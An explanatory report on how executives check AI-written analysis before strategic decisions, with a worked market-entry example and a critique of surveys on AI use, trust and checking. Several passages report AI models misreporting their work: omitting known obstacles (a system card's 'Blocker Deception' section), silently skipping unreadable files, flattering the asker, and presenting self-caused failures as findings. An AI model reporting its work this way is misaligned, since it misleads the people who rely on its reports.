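# How senior leaders verify AI-generated analysis used in strategic decisions

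## What does it mean to verify AI-generated analysis before a strategic decision?

Company leaders have always based decisions on papers written by other people, and AI systems now write part of those papers. They gather research, build forecasts, summarise long reports and sometimes draft the recommendation. Verifying this work means finding out whether it is right before anyone acts on it. Leaders also judge consultants' reports without redoing the work, but they can call the consultant to ask where a number came from, and the consultant has a reputation to lose.

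In this report, a senior leader is a chief executive, another member of the C-suite (such as the head of finance, operations or technology), a board director or the head of a public body. A strategic decision is one that commits large resources and is hard to reverse. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026), a survey of 500 top executives by the research arm of a consulting firm, defines strategic decisions in nearly the same way, and its examples include market entry, major investments and acquisitions. Deloitte, another consulting firm, borrows Amazon's distinction between "two-way door" decisions, which a company can reverse and so may make quickly, and "one-way door" decisions, which call for slow and methodical work.

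AI-generated analysis includes research, forecasts, summaries, scenarios and recommendations that an AI system produced wholly or partly. Partly generated work is included because several people can work on a paper and still leave in a number that no human worked out. Verification means testing an output against something other than the output itself, such as a source document, a recalculation or an independent expert. Reading a paper closely and finding it persuasive does not count as verification, and neither does asking the same chatbot whether it is sure.

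Trust is a leader's stated confidence in AI output. Reliance is acting on that output, whether or not anyone has checked it, and overreliance is acting on it when it is wrong. Disclosure means telling colleagues, the board, investors or the public that AI contributed.

### Trust without checking, and the reverse

Trust alone doesn't determine whether leaders check an AI-generated analysis. Checking depends at least as much on time, access to the sources and whether anyone has set up a procedure. A finance director may trust a bookkeeper completely and still reconcile the accounts every month because that is the routine. Another may distrust an AI forecast but use it unchecked because the meeting is in forty minutes.

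In August and September 2025, Capgemini Research Institute asked executives about trust in AI and verification of its output. Some 48% reported above-average trust in AI for decision-making, defined as confidence that AI can perform tasks and support decisions accurately and consistently. When asked about their concerns, 52% named an inability to verify the quality or relevance of AI output. Only 25% of organisations had systems to validate, explain and review such output, though 51% of executives said these would help them. The 48% and 52% come from separate questions, so many executives may belong to both groups. Neither figure measures whether executives checked the sources behind an analysis.

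Trust also varied by job, and the differences are hard to interpret as judgments of the technology. Heads of strategy and human resources reported more trust than technology chiefs did, and chief executives, finance chiefs and operations chiefs reported the least.

As an AI tool improves, people see fewer errors, so they may grow more confident in it and check its output less often. The errors that remain are also more likely to be plausible ones. Yves Caseau, chief data and information officer at the tyre maker Michelin, told Capgemini that AI is usually right, and that someone who trusts it blindly may miss the times it is wrong.

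### The path of a board paper

Suppose a Danish heat pump maker is considering entering Poland at a cost of €60 million. Its board will decide in three weeks.

An analyst starts with a folder containing trade statistics, two market reports, the rules of a Polish subsidy scheme, the company's own margins and scanned notes of interviews with eleven Polish distributors. The analyst may already use AI at this point to search for more material. The analyst can check what the search finds, but nobody later in the process will know what it missed.

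The AI system then writes a thirty-page analysis with a demand forecast and three options for entering the market: build a plant, buy a local firm, or export through a distributor. The analysis is easier to check thoroughly now than at any later stage, because the files, the prompt and the draft are all on one machine. Even so, the analyst cannot see which options the model passed over, or why the forecast assumes one growth rate and not another. The model will give a reason if asked, but it generates that reason as new text, which may not describe how it produced the analysis.

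Next the analyst cuts thirty pages to twelve, corrects what looks odd and moves the text into the company's template. After that, readers can't tell which passages the analyst checked and which the analyst just left alone.

The executive who sponsors the project gets the twelve pages, but not the prompt or the folder. This person knows the industry far better than the analyst does and might spot a growth rate that no distributor in Poland would believe, but cannot tell from the paper alone whether the rate came from a statistic or from the model. The executive may also have an AI assistant shorten the paper to four pages for the board, which adds another layer of AI processing.

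The directors find those four pages in a pack of several hundred. They can question the executive, ask for an outside opinion or postpone the decision, but they won't know that AI wrote any of it unless someone tells them. They may also use AI themselves. Capgemini Research Institute retells the case of a man who chairs two Swiss boards and used ChatGPT to turn board materials into discussion questions and decision options. A director who did this with the Polish paper would be four steps removed from the distributors' interviews. Directors have the most authority to stop the project, but they have less material to test it with than anyone else in the chain. This is one reason why having a human somewhere in the chain is weak protection. Deloitte relays a warning from the European Union's data protection supervisor against assuming that a "human in the loop" ensures safety.

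Capgemini outlines an example of a market-entry decision in seven steps. AI retrieves past cases and key metrics, combines colleagues' views, stress-tests the options and later monitors the launch, while the executive makes the final decision. Product and operations teams check whether the plan is feasible, but nobody compares the retrieved cases and metrics with the originals at any step.

The most consequential moment may come before any of this checking can start. Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director at Serviceplan Group, argues in the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) that AI narrows the field before leaders meet. It offers a few promising directions within minutes, and the leaders then weigh those instead of asking what the opportunity is. They can test three options rigorously without ever asking whether those were the right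 three. In the Danish case, for example, perhaps nobody asks about Romania. This is an opinion article without measurements, and human analysts also give leaders short lists of options. It is harder to dismiss her point that a coherent framing now takes almost no effort to produce, while criticising one takes as much as it ever did.

### What can go wrong, and what a source check catches

The most familiar form of verification is the source check, in which someone opens the cited document and compares it with the claim. This works well for catching some errors but doesn't help with others.

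| Error | In the heat-pump paper | Does a source check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A footnote cites a ministry report that does not exist | Yes |
| Wrong figure | The market report has 140,000 units a year, the paper 410,000 | Yes, if the figure has a source; a figure the model calculated needs recalculation |
| Stale fact | The subsidy rules were correct two years ago and have since changed | Only if the checker also looks for a newer version |
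| Faulty inference | Sales rose in a year of high gas prices, so the paper projects the same growth for a decade | No |
| Omitted option or risk | Nothing on Romania, or on a rival's half-built plant | No |
| Framing that flatters the asker | The executive asked for "the case for Poland" and got it | No |
| Missing data passed over in silence | The model could not read the scanned interviews and did not mention it | No |

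So a paper can contain any of the last four even if every footnote is correct. An omission has no footnote to check. Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, can consist entirely of true statements chosen because the asker hoped to hear them.

Faulty inference is perhaps the most dangerous of the four, because checking the numbers can make the reader more confident in a wrong conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on its own staff's work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, was asked to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget, the cap on how much text they could process, too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who looked up the failed runs would have found them just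 as reported, but GPT-6 Astra had mistaken the effect of its own low budget for evidence about the models' abilities.

### Why strategy is harder to check than code

A programmer who doubts a piece of AI-written code can test it, and arithmetic is even easier to check. Code tests pass or fail within minutes, and the programmer can repeat them later. They cover only what someone thought to test, but they give an answer before anyone depends on the code.

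By contrast, the outcome of the Polish plant will be known in perhaps five years, when the analyst has changed jobs and the AI model is long out of use. The company will make this decision only once, so it can't compare the outcome with what would have happened if it had stayed out of Poland. If the plant loses money, the cause may be a bad forecast, a fall in gas prices or a poor manager. The outcome alone therefore can't show whether the paper was sound.

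A board that judges analysis only by the results of its decisions will learn very slowly whether the analysis is good. Suppose that good analysis leads to a successful market entry 60% of the time and poor analysis 40%, and that the board starts with no idea which kind it is getting. One success, at a cost of €60 million, raises the probability that the analysis is good only from 50% to 60%. Each further success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the board needs eight more successes than failures before it can be 95% sure. If the analysis really is good, that takes forty decisions on average, or twenty years for a company that enters two new markets a year. The percentages are made up, but more realistic ones would do little to make the method practical. The calculation also assumes that everybody agrees on what counted as a success, and disagreement would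 lengthen the wait.

Before a strategic decision, leaders therefore have to check the analysis's sources, calculations, reasoning and range of options. These checks can show that the case for Poland is badly made, but not that choosing Poland will be profitable.

### How reliable current models are

Epoch's tests come closest to the work that goes into a board paper. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the group gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two top-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. According to Hong and colleagues, work of that standard from a human would have been rejected or sent back for revision every time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those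 two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

A score of 65% measures points of quality, so it does not mean that a third of the sentences are false. Epoch did not test board papers, but the pattern in its results probably applies to them. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks that called for judgement, and a market-entry paper involves a good deal of open-ended judgement.

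AI agents are improving fast. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually managed it at the first attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, on a benchmark of real freelance projects from architecture to data analysis, the best agent did 15.8% of the work to a professional standard, up from 2.5% when the benchmark came out. That agent ran on Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relayed early testers' complaints that responses were confusing and that the models ended some tasks too soon. OpenAI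 believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

Leaders will not find a single dependable error rate for AI-generated analysis. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI described the changes as fixes and said that most such tests vary by a few points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the company's technical document did not give the number of test items. A hallucination is normally an invented or false statement, so even a more reliable rate would not cover options the analysis left out or files the AI did not read.

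There is some direct evidence that AI models fail to mention obstacles they know about. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its November models, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". According to the summary of the card's main findings in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In the Danish company, the obstacle would be the unreadable scans. If the draft left them out, the analyst would have to notice unaided that the paragraph on distributors' opinions drew on none of the eleven interviews.

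## How many senior leaders use AI in strategic decisions, and how many say they check it?

About six in ten top executives at very large companies say they use AI in strategic decisions at least occasionally. About eight in ten American executives who use AI at work say they always or usually check its output before using it. These figures come from separate surveys of different people, and neither sponsor asked leaders to describe what they had checked before making a particular strategic decision.

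### Who ran the surveys

Most of the surveys come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Capgemini advises other firms on AI. Confluent, which sells software that streams data between company systems in real time, surveyed 200 British chief executives, founders and other C-suite leaders for *Quick Thinking 2.0*. Milburn (2026) reported the results in March in *The AI influence*. Workiva, which makes software for preparing company reports, announced its survey of finance, risk and sustainability professionals in *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026). Dataiku, which sells a platform for building AI systems, had the Harris Poll survey senior data executives, according to IT Brief UK.

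Research and media businesses ran several of the other surveys. The market research company GWI surveyed British business leaders, and Woollacott (2026) covered the findings in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed American office workers. Peck (2026) reported their answers on trust in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, and Batchelder (2026) reported their answers on checking in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, which also quoted a 2025 survey by the software maker SAP. The Financial Times surveyed its own panel of readers, and Decision Marketing reported on that survey in *UK bosses say data trust is a must*.

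For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked executives in four countries the same questions about AI. The researchers are economists at universities and central banks and had no product to promote.

IT Pro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports Confluent's finding that 91% of leaders would feel more confident using AI if it ran on real-time data. Confluent supplies real-time data, so it has a commercial interest in this figure, though that doesn't make it false. Confluent also reports that 85% are looking to hire a dedicated data streaming engineer, which would be a surprising priority for so many British business leaders.

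| Topic | Survey and date | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Own use of AI in a typical working week | Over two-thirds use it; the average is 1.5 hours |
| Use | Capgemini Research Institute, August to September 2025 | 500 C-suite executives, organisations above $10 billion in revenue | Use of AI tools to support or inform strategic decisions | 17% active, 42% selective, 31% experimenting, 9% interested but unclear how |
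| Use | Confluent, reported March 2026 | 200 UK chief executives, founders and C-suite leaders | Use of AI to make decisions | 62% |
| Use | GWI, in Woollacott, November 2026 | UK business leaders | AI as an everyday tool | 81% |
| Trust | Capgemini Research Institute, August to September 2025 | 488 C-suite executives | Level of trust in AI for decision-making | 48% above average |
| Trust | Charter, in Peck, August 2026 | 503 executives, 1,547 managers and 2,952 other staff in the US, all AI users | Trust AI more than own judgment | 32.8% of executives, 34.8% of managers, 16.3% of other staff |
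| Trust | SAP, in Batchelder, 2025 | Executives | Trust AI for business advice more than colleagues or friends | 74% |
| Trust | Dataiku, in IT Brief UK, October 2025 | Over 800 senior data executives, companies above $1 billion in revenue | Would stake their job on a business decision made by an AI agent | 85% in the UK, the highest of any country |
| Trust | Workiva, May 2026 | 2,272 professionals, including 847 C-level executives | Confidence in AI output without human review | 84% of executives at least somewhat confident |
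| Checking | Charter, in Batchelder, August 2026 | As above | Fact-check AI output before using it | 81% of executives and 71% of workers, always or usually |
| Checking | Financial Times, in Decision Marketing | Over 500 decision-makers on its reader panel | Verify information across several sources more than before | 77% |
| Errors | Workiva, May 2026 | As above | Internal audits found AI errors that had reached the board or outsiders | 26% of executives |
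| Errors | GWI, in Woollacott, November 2026 | As above | Made a major decision on an AI insight that proved wrong or misleading | 56% |

### How much leaders use AI

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Yotzov and colleagues, because they did the most to make sure their respondents were real executives. In the United States and Britain, recruiters telephoned people to confirm their job and company before adding them to the panel, and panel members are not paid. The economists warn that paid online surveys of groups such as executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents according to one earlier study.

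More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) used AI in a typical working week. The average was 1.5 hours a week. A quarter reported no use, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's summary of the paper. If the average counts those people as zero, the executives who do use AI spend about two hours a week on it. Chief executives used it more than finance chiefs did. The same team surveyed about 3,000 American employees, who averaged 1.8 hours. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes this as similar to the figure for American executives. These data don't support the idea that leaders use AI far more than their staff do.

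Two hours a week is a poor measure of a chatbot's influence, because a director can get a summary of a 300-page board pack in a minute and then rely on it for the whole meeting. The figure also leaves out analysis that other people generated with AI. The directors in the heat pump example could truthfully report no AI use and still base a €60 million decision on a paper that AI wrote.

Capgemini Research Institute asked executives directly about using AI in strategic decisions. It defined "active" use as using AI at several stages of such decisions as standard practice, and "selective" use as using it only in isolated decisions or scenarios. The two groups made up 17% and 42% of executives, for a total of 59%, or roughly six in ten. Most of the rest were experimenting with AI, so they may well have seen AI output on a strategic question without counting it as use.

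The answers differed a good deal by job:

| | Active | Selective | Experimenting | Interested but unclear how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 17% | 37% | 41% | 5% |
| Technology chiefs | 26% | 48% | 22% | 5% |
| Other C-suite executives | 10% | 40% | 34% | 14% |

Technology chiefs raise the average, but chief executives and finance chiefs more often handle market entry and acquisitions. Among chief executives, 54% used AI actively or selectively.

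Even these answers may describe something broader than strategic decisions. Capgemini reports that 92% of the active users used AI in this way at least daily, but companies make strategic decisions, such as whether to enter a market, less often than that. These users probably counted reading and preparation for decisions, and perhaps their general office work too. When asked about AI's main role in their decision-making, only 29% said it augmented or challenged their strategic thinking. Most of the others named research and analysis, or help with emails, meeting notes and documents.

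Research can still shape a decision, as the short list of options did in the Danish example. But the 59% includes both chief executives who ask for a two-page summary of an industry and those who ask for a verdict on a strategy. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, comes close to asking for a verdict. According to Capgemini, he drafts a strategy with colleagues, then has AI compare it with competitors' plans, give it a letter grade and recommend improvements.

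AI is less common when leaders meet as a group. Only 7% of the executives Capgemini surveyed said they used it actively in all group meetings, and another 23% in certain ones. A few firms have gone further. General Atlantic, an American investment firm, added a non-voting AI called Ada to its five-person investment committee. Ada analyses 45 years of deal data and agrees with the humans 80–90% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing who was right when they disagreed, or whether the humans saw Ada's opinion before forming their own.

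Confluent's 62% is close to Capgemini's 59% partly by coincidence. Confluent's page describes these leaders as using AI "to make their decisions", while IT Pro and Milburn both report that they use it for most of their decisions. If the news reports have the wording right, the nearest equivalent in Capgemini's survey is the 17% who use AI as standard practice, which is far below Confluent's 62%.

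The British leaders' answers also covered many kinds of decision. According to IT Pro, 27% used AI for hiring and firing, 25% for managing people and 47% for deciding whether to use AI. 59% told Confluent that they still frequently relied on gut instinct. Even if Confluent had chosen its 200 respondents at random, the 62% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way.

For strategic decisions, Capgemini's figures are the better guide because the firm published its question and definitions. The figures cover only very large organisations, whereas the German part of Yotzov and colleagues' sample could include a firm with a single employee. They are also more than a year old, and use has probably risen since. The executives Capgemini surveyed expected active use to reach 38% within one to three years. GWI's figure of 81% for everyday use in November 2026 also suggests a rise,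 but everyday use covers much more than strategy.

A single figure for AI use can mislead, because estimates vary widely. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent studies of adoption by companies differ by more than a factor of ten. The US government's Business Trends and Outlook Survey put the share of businesses using AI at 5% in February 2024 and 18% in December 2025. The consulting firm McKinsey found that 88% of organisations used it in at least one function in 2025. Yotzov and colleagues' own figure was 69% of firms.

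### How far leaders trust it

Charter found that about a third of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, twice the share among staff without managerial duties. This result drew the most attention because it seems to show that the most experienced people place the least value on their experience. The difference between executives and managers could be due to chance, but the difference between executives and other staff is too large for that.

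Charter's "executives" include vice presidents, owners and founders, so not all of them are senior leaders in this report's sense. Charter also surveyed only people who already used AI at work, at companies with at least 100 employees, so the headline figure needs correcting for executives who don't use AI. If a quarter of executives don't use it, as in the four-country survey, and none of those trust it over themselves, then about 25% of all executives would trust AI over themselves. This is only a rough correction because it mixes two different populations.

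Charter's question covered work decisions in general, so it is also unclear what kind of decision respondents had in mind. A chief executive may be right to trust AI over their own judgment on Polish subsidy law, but it would be more worrying if they did so on whether a rival will start a price war. As Peck points out, the question measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI's advice when the decision matters.

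Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, thinks the difference arises partly because AI is good at summaries and high-level answers, which are much of what leaders need, while their staff deal with the specifics, where its weaknesses show. He told Peck that AI also suits executives with a "seldom wrong, never in doubt" tendency. The explanation about summaries is plausible. If it is right, it also makes checking harder, because an executive who sees only the summary has fewer chances to notice errors in the analysis behind it.

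Some survey sponsors asked leaders to compare AI with other people instead. In SAP's survey, 74% of leaders preferred AI's business advice to that of colleagues or friends, but many friends know little about the executive's business. IT Pro reports that 46% of leaders in Confluent's survey relied on AI more than on their colleagues' advice. In Charter's survey, executives were more than twice as likely as other workers to trust AI over a knowledgeable colleague, according to Batchelder. Elliott described a finance chief who put the marketing chief's campaign into ChatGPT and then quizzed her on it, though she had spent weeks on the work and knew the context.

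The executives Capgemini surveyed look more cautious. Only 17% reported high or full trust in AI, and 31% chose the mildest of the three positive answers, for a total of 48% with above-average trust. Another 28% neither trusted nor distrusted AI, and 23% reported less trust than that. Among their top three risks, 53% listed poor, biased or hallucinated output and 45% listed over-reliance.

Capgemini also asked what executives tend to do when AI contradicts their judgment. Only 1% follow its recommendation, while 16% override it. The largest group, 39%, explain their reasoning to the AI, ask about the basis for its answer and try to reach a better decision with it. Another 17% have the AI redo the analysis or produce a new recommendation, and 27% discuss the matter with their team.

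That 1% is hard to reconcile with the third in Charter's survey who trust AI over themselves. The two firms surveyed different people a year apart, but the situations also differ. When AI visibly contradicts a leader, the leader has a specific claim to dispute. IT Pro reports that 70% of the leaders Confluent surveyed second-guess their own judgment when it conflicts with AI, which is still well short of deferring to it. The risk may be greater when the AI agrees with the leader, or when the leader has no opinion yet, because no conflict prompts a second look.

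In Capgemini's survey, more than half of leaders investigate a disagreement by going back to the AI. Asking the AI for its reasons may well improve a decision, but it doesn't verify the analysis. The survey's five options didn't include opening the source documents or recalculating the figures, so we don't know how many executives would have done that.

Workiva's 84% is the share of executives who were confident that what AI produced for an annual report would be accurate even if nobody reviewed it. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* reports that 45% were very confident and 39% somewhat confident. The figure among practitioners was 76%, according to FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*. An annual report mostly describes what has already happened, and accountants can compare it with the company's books, so confidence in one is weak evidence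 of confidence in a ten-year forecast of Polish heat pump sales. The result also doesn't show that these companies skip human review, because the executives only said how confident they would be in unreviewed output and may review all of it.

They were much less sure of their own data, with only 11% telling Workiva that it was good enough for AI use. Junko Swain, the company's chief accounting officer, suggested to Accounting Today that executives may feel confident about AI in the abstract but less so about their own organisation. Other software firms have found similar contradictions. OneStream reported that 79% of executives believed their data governance could support large-scale AI adoption, while 61% second-guessed their data at least once a month.

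Dataiku's result needs the most caution. Respondents risked nothing by saying in a survey that they would stake their jobs on an AI agent's decision. They were also data executives, whose careers depend on such systems working. Decision Marketing reports that a Financial Times panel was more sceptical, with 88% believing that AI increased the risk of missing nuance or context and 82% worrying that it reinforced confirmation bias. However, the FT sells human journalism, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

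### How many say they check

In Charter's survey, the most direct evidence on this question, 81% of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI output before using it. They trust AI more than their staff do but also report checking it more, which is further evidence that trust alone does not determine how much people check.

The respondents decided for themselves what counted as a fact-check. Some may have opened every source, while others may have reread the answer for anything odd or asked a second AI system, as Woollacott reports some British leaders do. Charter's figure therefore does not measure how many executives verify AI output in the stricter sense.

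Executives who "usually" check AI outputs may also leave some of the analysis behind a decision unchecked. For example, a market-entry paper might rely on ten outputs, such as a growth rate, a tariff and a competitor's market share. If an executive checks four out of five outputs, chosen at random, the chance that all ten get checked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The real risk is smaller because sensible people check the important numbers first, but they have to know which numbers those are.

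Checking more often does not stop some executives from using AI outputs they doubt. Elliott told Batchelder that executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to do this. The ratio is hard to judge without the underlying percentages. If 3% of workers use outputs they doubt, about 10% of executives do, but if 20% of workers do, the figure for executives is 66%.

Elliott says this is "almost certainly" because executives are less afraid that a mistake will cost them their job. That may be part of the reason, but Charter's numbers don't establish the cause, and lack of time is at least as plausible. In Confluent's survey, 62% of leaders said there wasn't enough time to analyse data before a decision was due, according to IT Pro, and 82% said they had to choose between a fast decision and an informed one. An executive might also reasonably use a doubtful figure while telling everyone that it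 is doubtful.

The Financial Times asked about comparing several sources, which is closer to verification, but its 77% is the share of leaders who reported doing this more than before. That would include a leader who went from checking no claims to checking one in twenty, but not one who has always checked every claim. The question also covered all kinds of information, including news and advice from people, so the 77% is not a measure of how many leaders verify AI output.

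Three-quarters of the leaders in the same panel were holding back decisions because they didn't know which data to trust, according to Decision Marketing. Some delay may be worthwhile when a decision is hard to reverse, but only if someone uses the time to find out which data are right.

Some evidence, mainly one survey of Americans who use AI at work, supports the claim that most executives check AI output. It is still unknown how many executives check the analysis behind an acquisition or a new factory. They may check it more carefully than usual because so much money is at stake, or less carefully because they assume that the analyst, the finance team and the sponsoring executive have already checked it.

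### How often errors get through

In Workiva's survey, 26% of executives said that internal audits had found AI errors that reached external audiences or board members. Press reports have misstated this result. Lagonsin (2026), in *Executives trust AI despite errors, Workiva survey finds*, wrote that the audits had caught the errors before they reached those readers, which reverses the meaning. Associations Now's *Reports* (2026) gave the 26% as a share of all respondents, though it refers only to executives.

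Reports of the sample size also differ. Workiva's announcement lists 2,272 professionals, including 847 C-level executives, and a separate group of 367 institutional investors, for a total of 2,639 people. Associations Now reported more than 2,700 professionals plus over 350 investors, but 2,700 is too high even with the investors included. Corporate Compliance Insights' *26% of Execs Say Audit Has Caught Public-Facing AI Mistake* (2026) gives "more than 2,200", which agrees with the announcement.

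The 26% is the share of executives who reported an AI error that reviewers missed and internal auditors later found, not the share of AI-assisted reports that contain errors. A company whose auditors never look for AI errors will have none to report, so the true share of companies where an error has got through could be well above 26%. A yes is also a good sign, because it means somebody at the company was still checking after publication.

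GWI's 56% is more alarming and more relevant because it concerns major decisions. Woollacott lists the consequences that the British leaders reported. Just under four in ten had to redo work internally, 36% had delayed decisions, 35% had customer complaints, 24% had reputational damage and 20% had weaker campaign performance. Woollacott also writes that "more than half (26%)" had financial losses, so either the wording or the number is wrong.

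The 26% figure is almost certainly right, and "more than half" is a mistake for "more than a quarter", because the list is in descending order and 26% fits between 35% and 24%. The phrase also can't mean more than half of the leaders who had made a wrong decision, because 26 is only 46% of 56.

The published numbers don't settle whether about 15% or 26% of all the leaders lost money. Woollacott presents the losses as results of the wrong decisions, which might mean that GWI asked only the 56% who reported such decisions. In that case, the share is about 15%. But 84% of leaders had seen at least one negative consequence of inaccurate AI output in their business, so GWI may have asked all the leaders about consequences, which would make it 26%.

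The leaders also decided for themselves which decisions counted as major. Customer complaints and weak campaigns sound more like the results of marketing or day-to-day management than of an acquisition. Most strategic decisions that leaders have based on AI are too recent to have failed visibly. An error in the analysis can come to light much sooner, but only if someone checks, for instance by opening the market report.

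A figure like 56% could also reflect a fairly low failure rate per decision. If every leader had made twenty major decisions with AI's help, each with a 4% chance of resting on a wrong insight that nobody caught in time, about 44% of leaders (0.96^20) would be expected to avoid such an error. The other 56% would have at least one to report. With five decisions each, the same result would require a failure rate of about 15%. We can't tell these cases apart from GWI's figure alone, though they would be very different for a board.

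For the same reason, the 56% figure does not contradict Charter's 81%. Leaders can check most of the AI output they use and still be misled once, and checking sources would not have caught some of the mistakes.

Surveys of people who run AI controls show that problems are common, but the surveys count different things. Accounting Today reports that in a survey by the accounting and compliance firm Schellman, 74% of AI governance professionals believed their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit today, yet 65% said it had experienced AI-related incidents or near-misses in the previous two years. Part of that 65% may reflect successful checking, because a near-miss can be an error that somebody caught in time. The data extraction company Parseur found that 69% of American business leaders at least sometimes discovered errors in data taken from documents. Those errors are in the data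 given to an AI system, and they can make its analysis wrong even when the model makes no mistake.

According to FM magazine, 89% of the institutional investors in Workiva's survey were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated information in company disclosures, and 47% said they actively searched for mistakes in it. Investors can check an annual report because it is public, but a board paper on an acquisition normally stays inside the company, so the company's own people have to find any errors in it.

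## How much of the gap between use and verification comes from survey design?

Probably more than half of the headline gap comes from comparing answers to different questions. The share of leaders who use AI in strategic decisions is about 35 percentage points higher than the share of organisations with a formal system for checking it. But a rough combination of existing surveys suggests that only about 13% of leaders use AI and say they check it less than "often". The 13% is also an imperfect measure of the gap, because it relies on leaders' own accounts of how carefully they check.

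### One group of leaders, several gaps

The same leaders, behaving the same way, can show a large or small gap depending on what a survey asks. Suppose 600 of 1,000 senior leaders use AI in strategic decisions, and 250 of the 1,000 say their organisation has a formal checking system. Subtracting 25% from 60% gives a gap of 35 percentage points. If the survey instead asks the 600 users how often they check AI output, and 474 of them (79%) say always or often, the remaining 126 use AI without regular checking. They make up 12.6% of all the leaders.

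These numbers are close to real survey results. Capgemini Research Institute found that 59% of executives use AI actively or selectively and 25% of organisations have a checking system. The 79% comes from *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026), a survey by AlphaSense, which sells AI research tools. Capgemini and AlphaSense surveyed different people, so the combined figures are only an illustration.

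| What the reporter compares | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users with leaders who have a formal system | 60% − 25% | 35 points |
| Users with the share of users who check always or often | 60% − 79% | −19 points |
| Users who check less than often, among all leaders | 126 ÷ 1,000 | 12.6% |
| Users who check less than often, among users | 126 ÷ 600 | 21% |
| Users who do not always check, if half of the 474 said "always" | 363 ÷ 1,000 | 36.3% |

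Confluent's 62% for use and Charter's 81% for fact-checking can't be compared directly, because the 62% is a share of all the leaders surveyed and the 81% is a share of AI users. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of −19 points, which is absurd because it would mean that more leaders check AI output than use it.

The 35-point gap is also misleading because it is only the lowest possible share of leaders who use AI without a formal checking system. Some of the 250 leaders with a system may not use AI. If all 250 use it, 350 users have no system, and if none do, all 600 users lack one. The share could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 60%.

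### Who is in the sample

Charter surveyed only people who already used AI at work, and AlphaSense describes its respondents as "AI-engaged leaders and decision-makers". Such samples can show how users behave but not how common AI use is. They may also leave out leaders who gave up on AI because checking it took too long.

Even two percentages from the same survey can be hard to combine. Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards* says that 84% of executives in Workiva's survey were confident in AI output without human review, and that one in four (26%) of "those same executives" reported errors that got through. A reader could easily conclude that the confident executives were the ones who reported errors. If Workiva asked all its executives both questions, the share who were confident and also reported errors could be anywhere from 10%,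 because the two figures add up to 110%, to 26%.

Percentages of companies and percentages of people can differ even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen attributes most of the variation to whom the surveys sampled and what they counted.

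Company size explains how 18% and 78% can both be right. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and are the heaviest users of AI. If nine firms with five employees each don't use AI and one firm with 500 employees does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 92% of the employees work at a firm that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, shows the effect within a single survey, where 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when the researchers weighted firms by employment.

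Decision Marketing's *British bosses now ask AI whether they should use AI* compared Confluent's 62% with an official finding that only one in six British businesses used AI. The figures could both be true, because the official one comes from the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, which weighted its survey to represent businesses by size and sector, and most businesses are small. That survey also can't detect AI that people use without their employer's knowledge. In AlphaSense's survey, 51% of respondents used tools that their IT department hadn't approved, and 36% of the C-suite used at least two such tools, a higher share than at any other level. A chief executive may therefore use AI daily at a company that reports using none.

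### Who counts as an executive

Charter counted vice presidents and owners as executives, and others also define the term broadly. Software company SAS surveyed 2,700 "decision-makers", whom Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) called executives. Workiva surveyed risk and sustainability professionals as well as finance staff, but Compare the Cloud's headline called the executives among them "finance executives".

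These labels affect the reported gap because a vice president may have the analyst's sources while a director has only a summary, as at the heat pump company. Counting both as executives probably makes directors seem to check more than they do.

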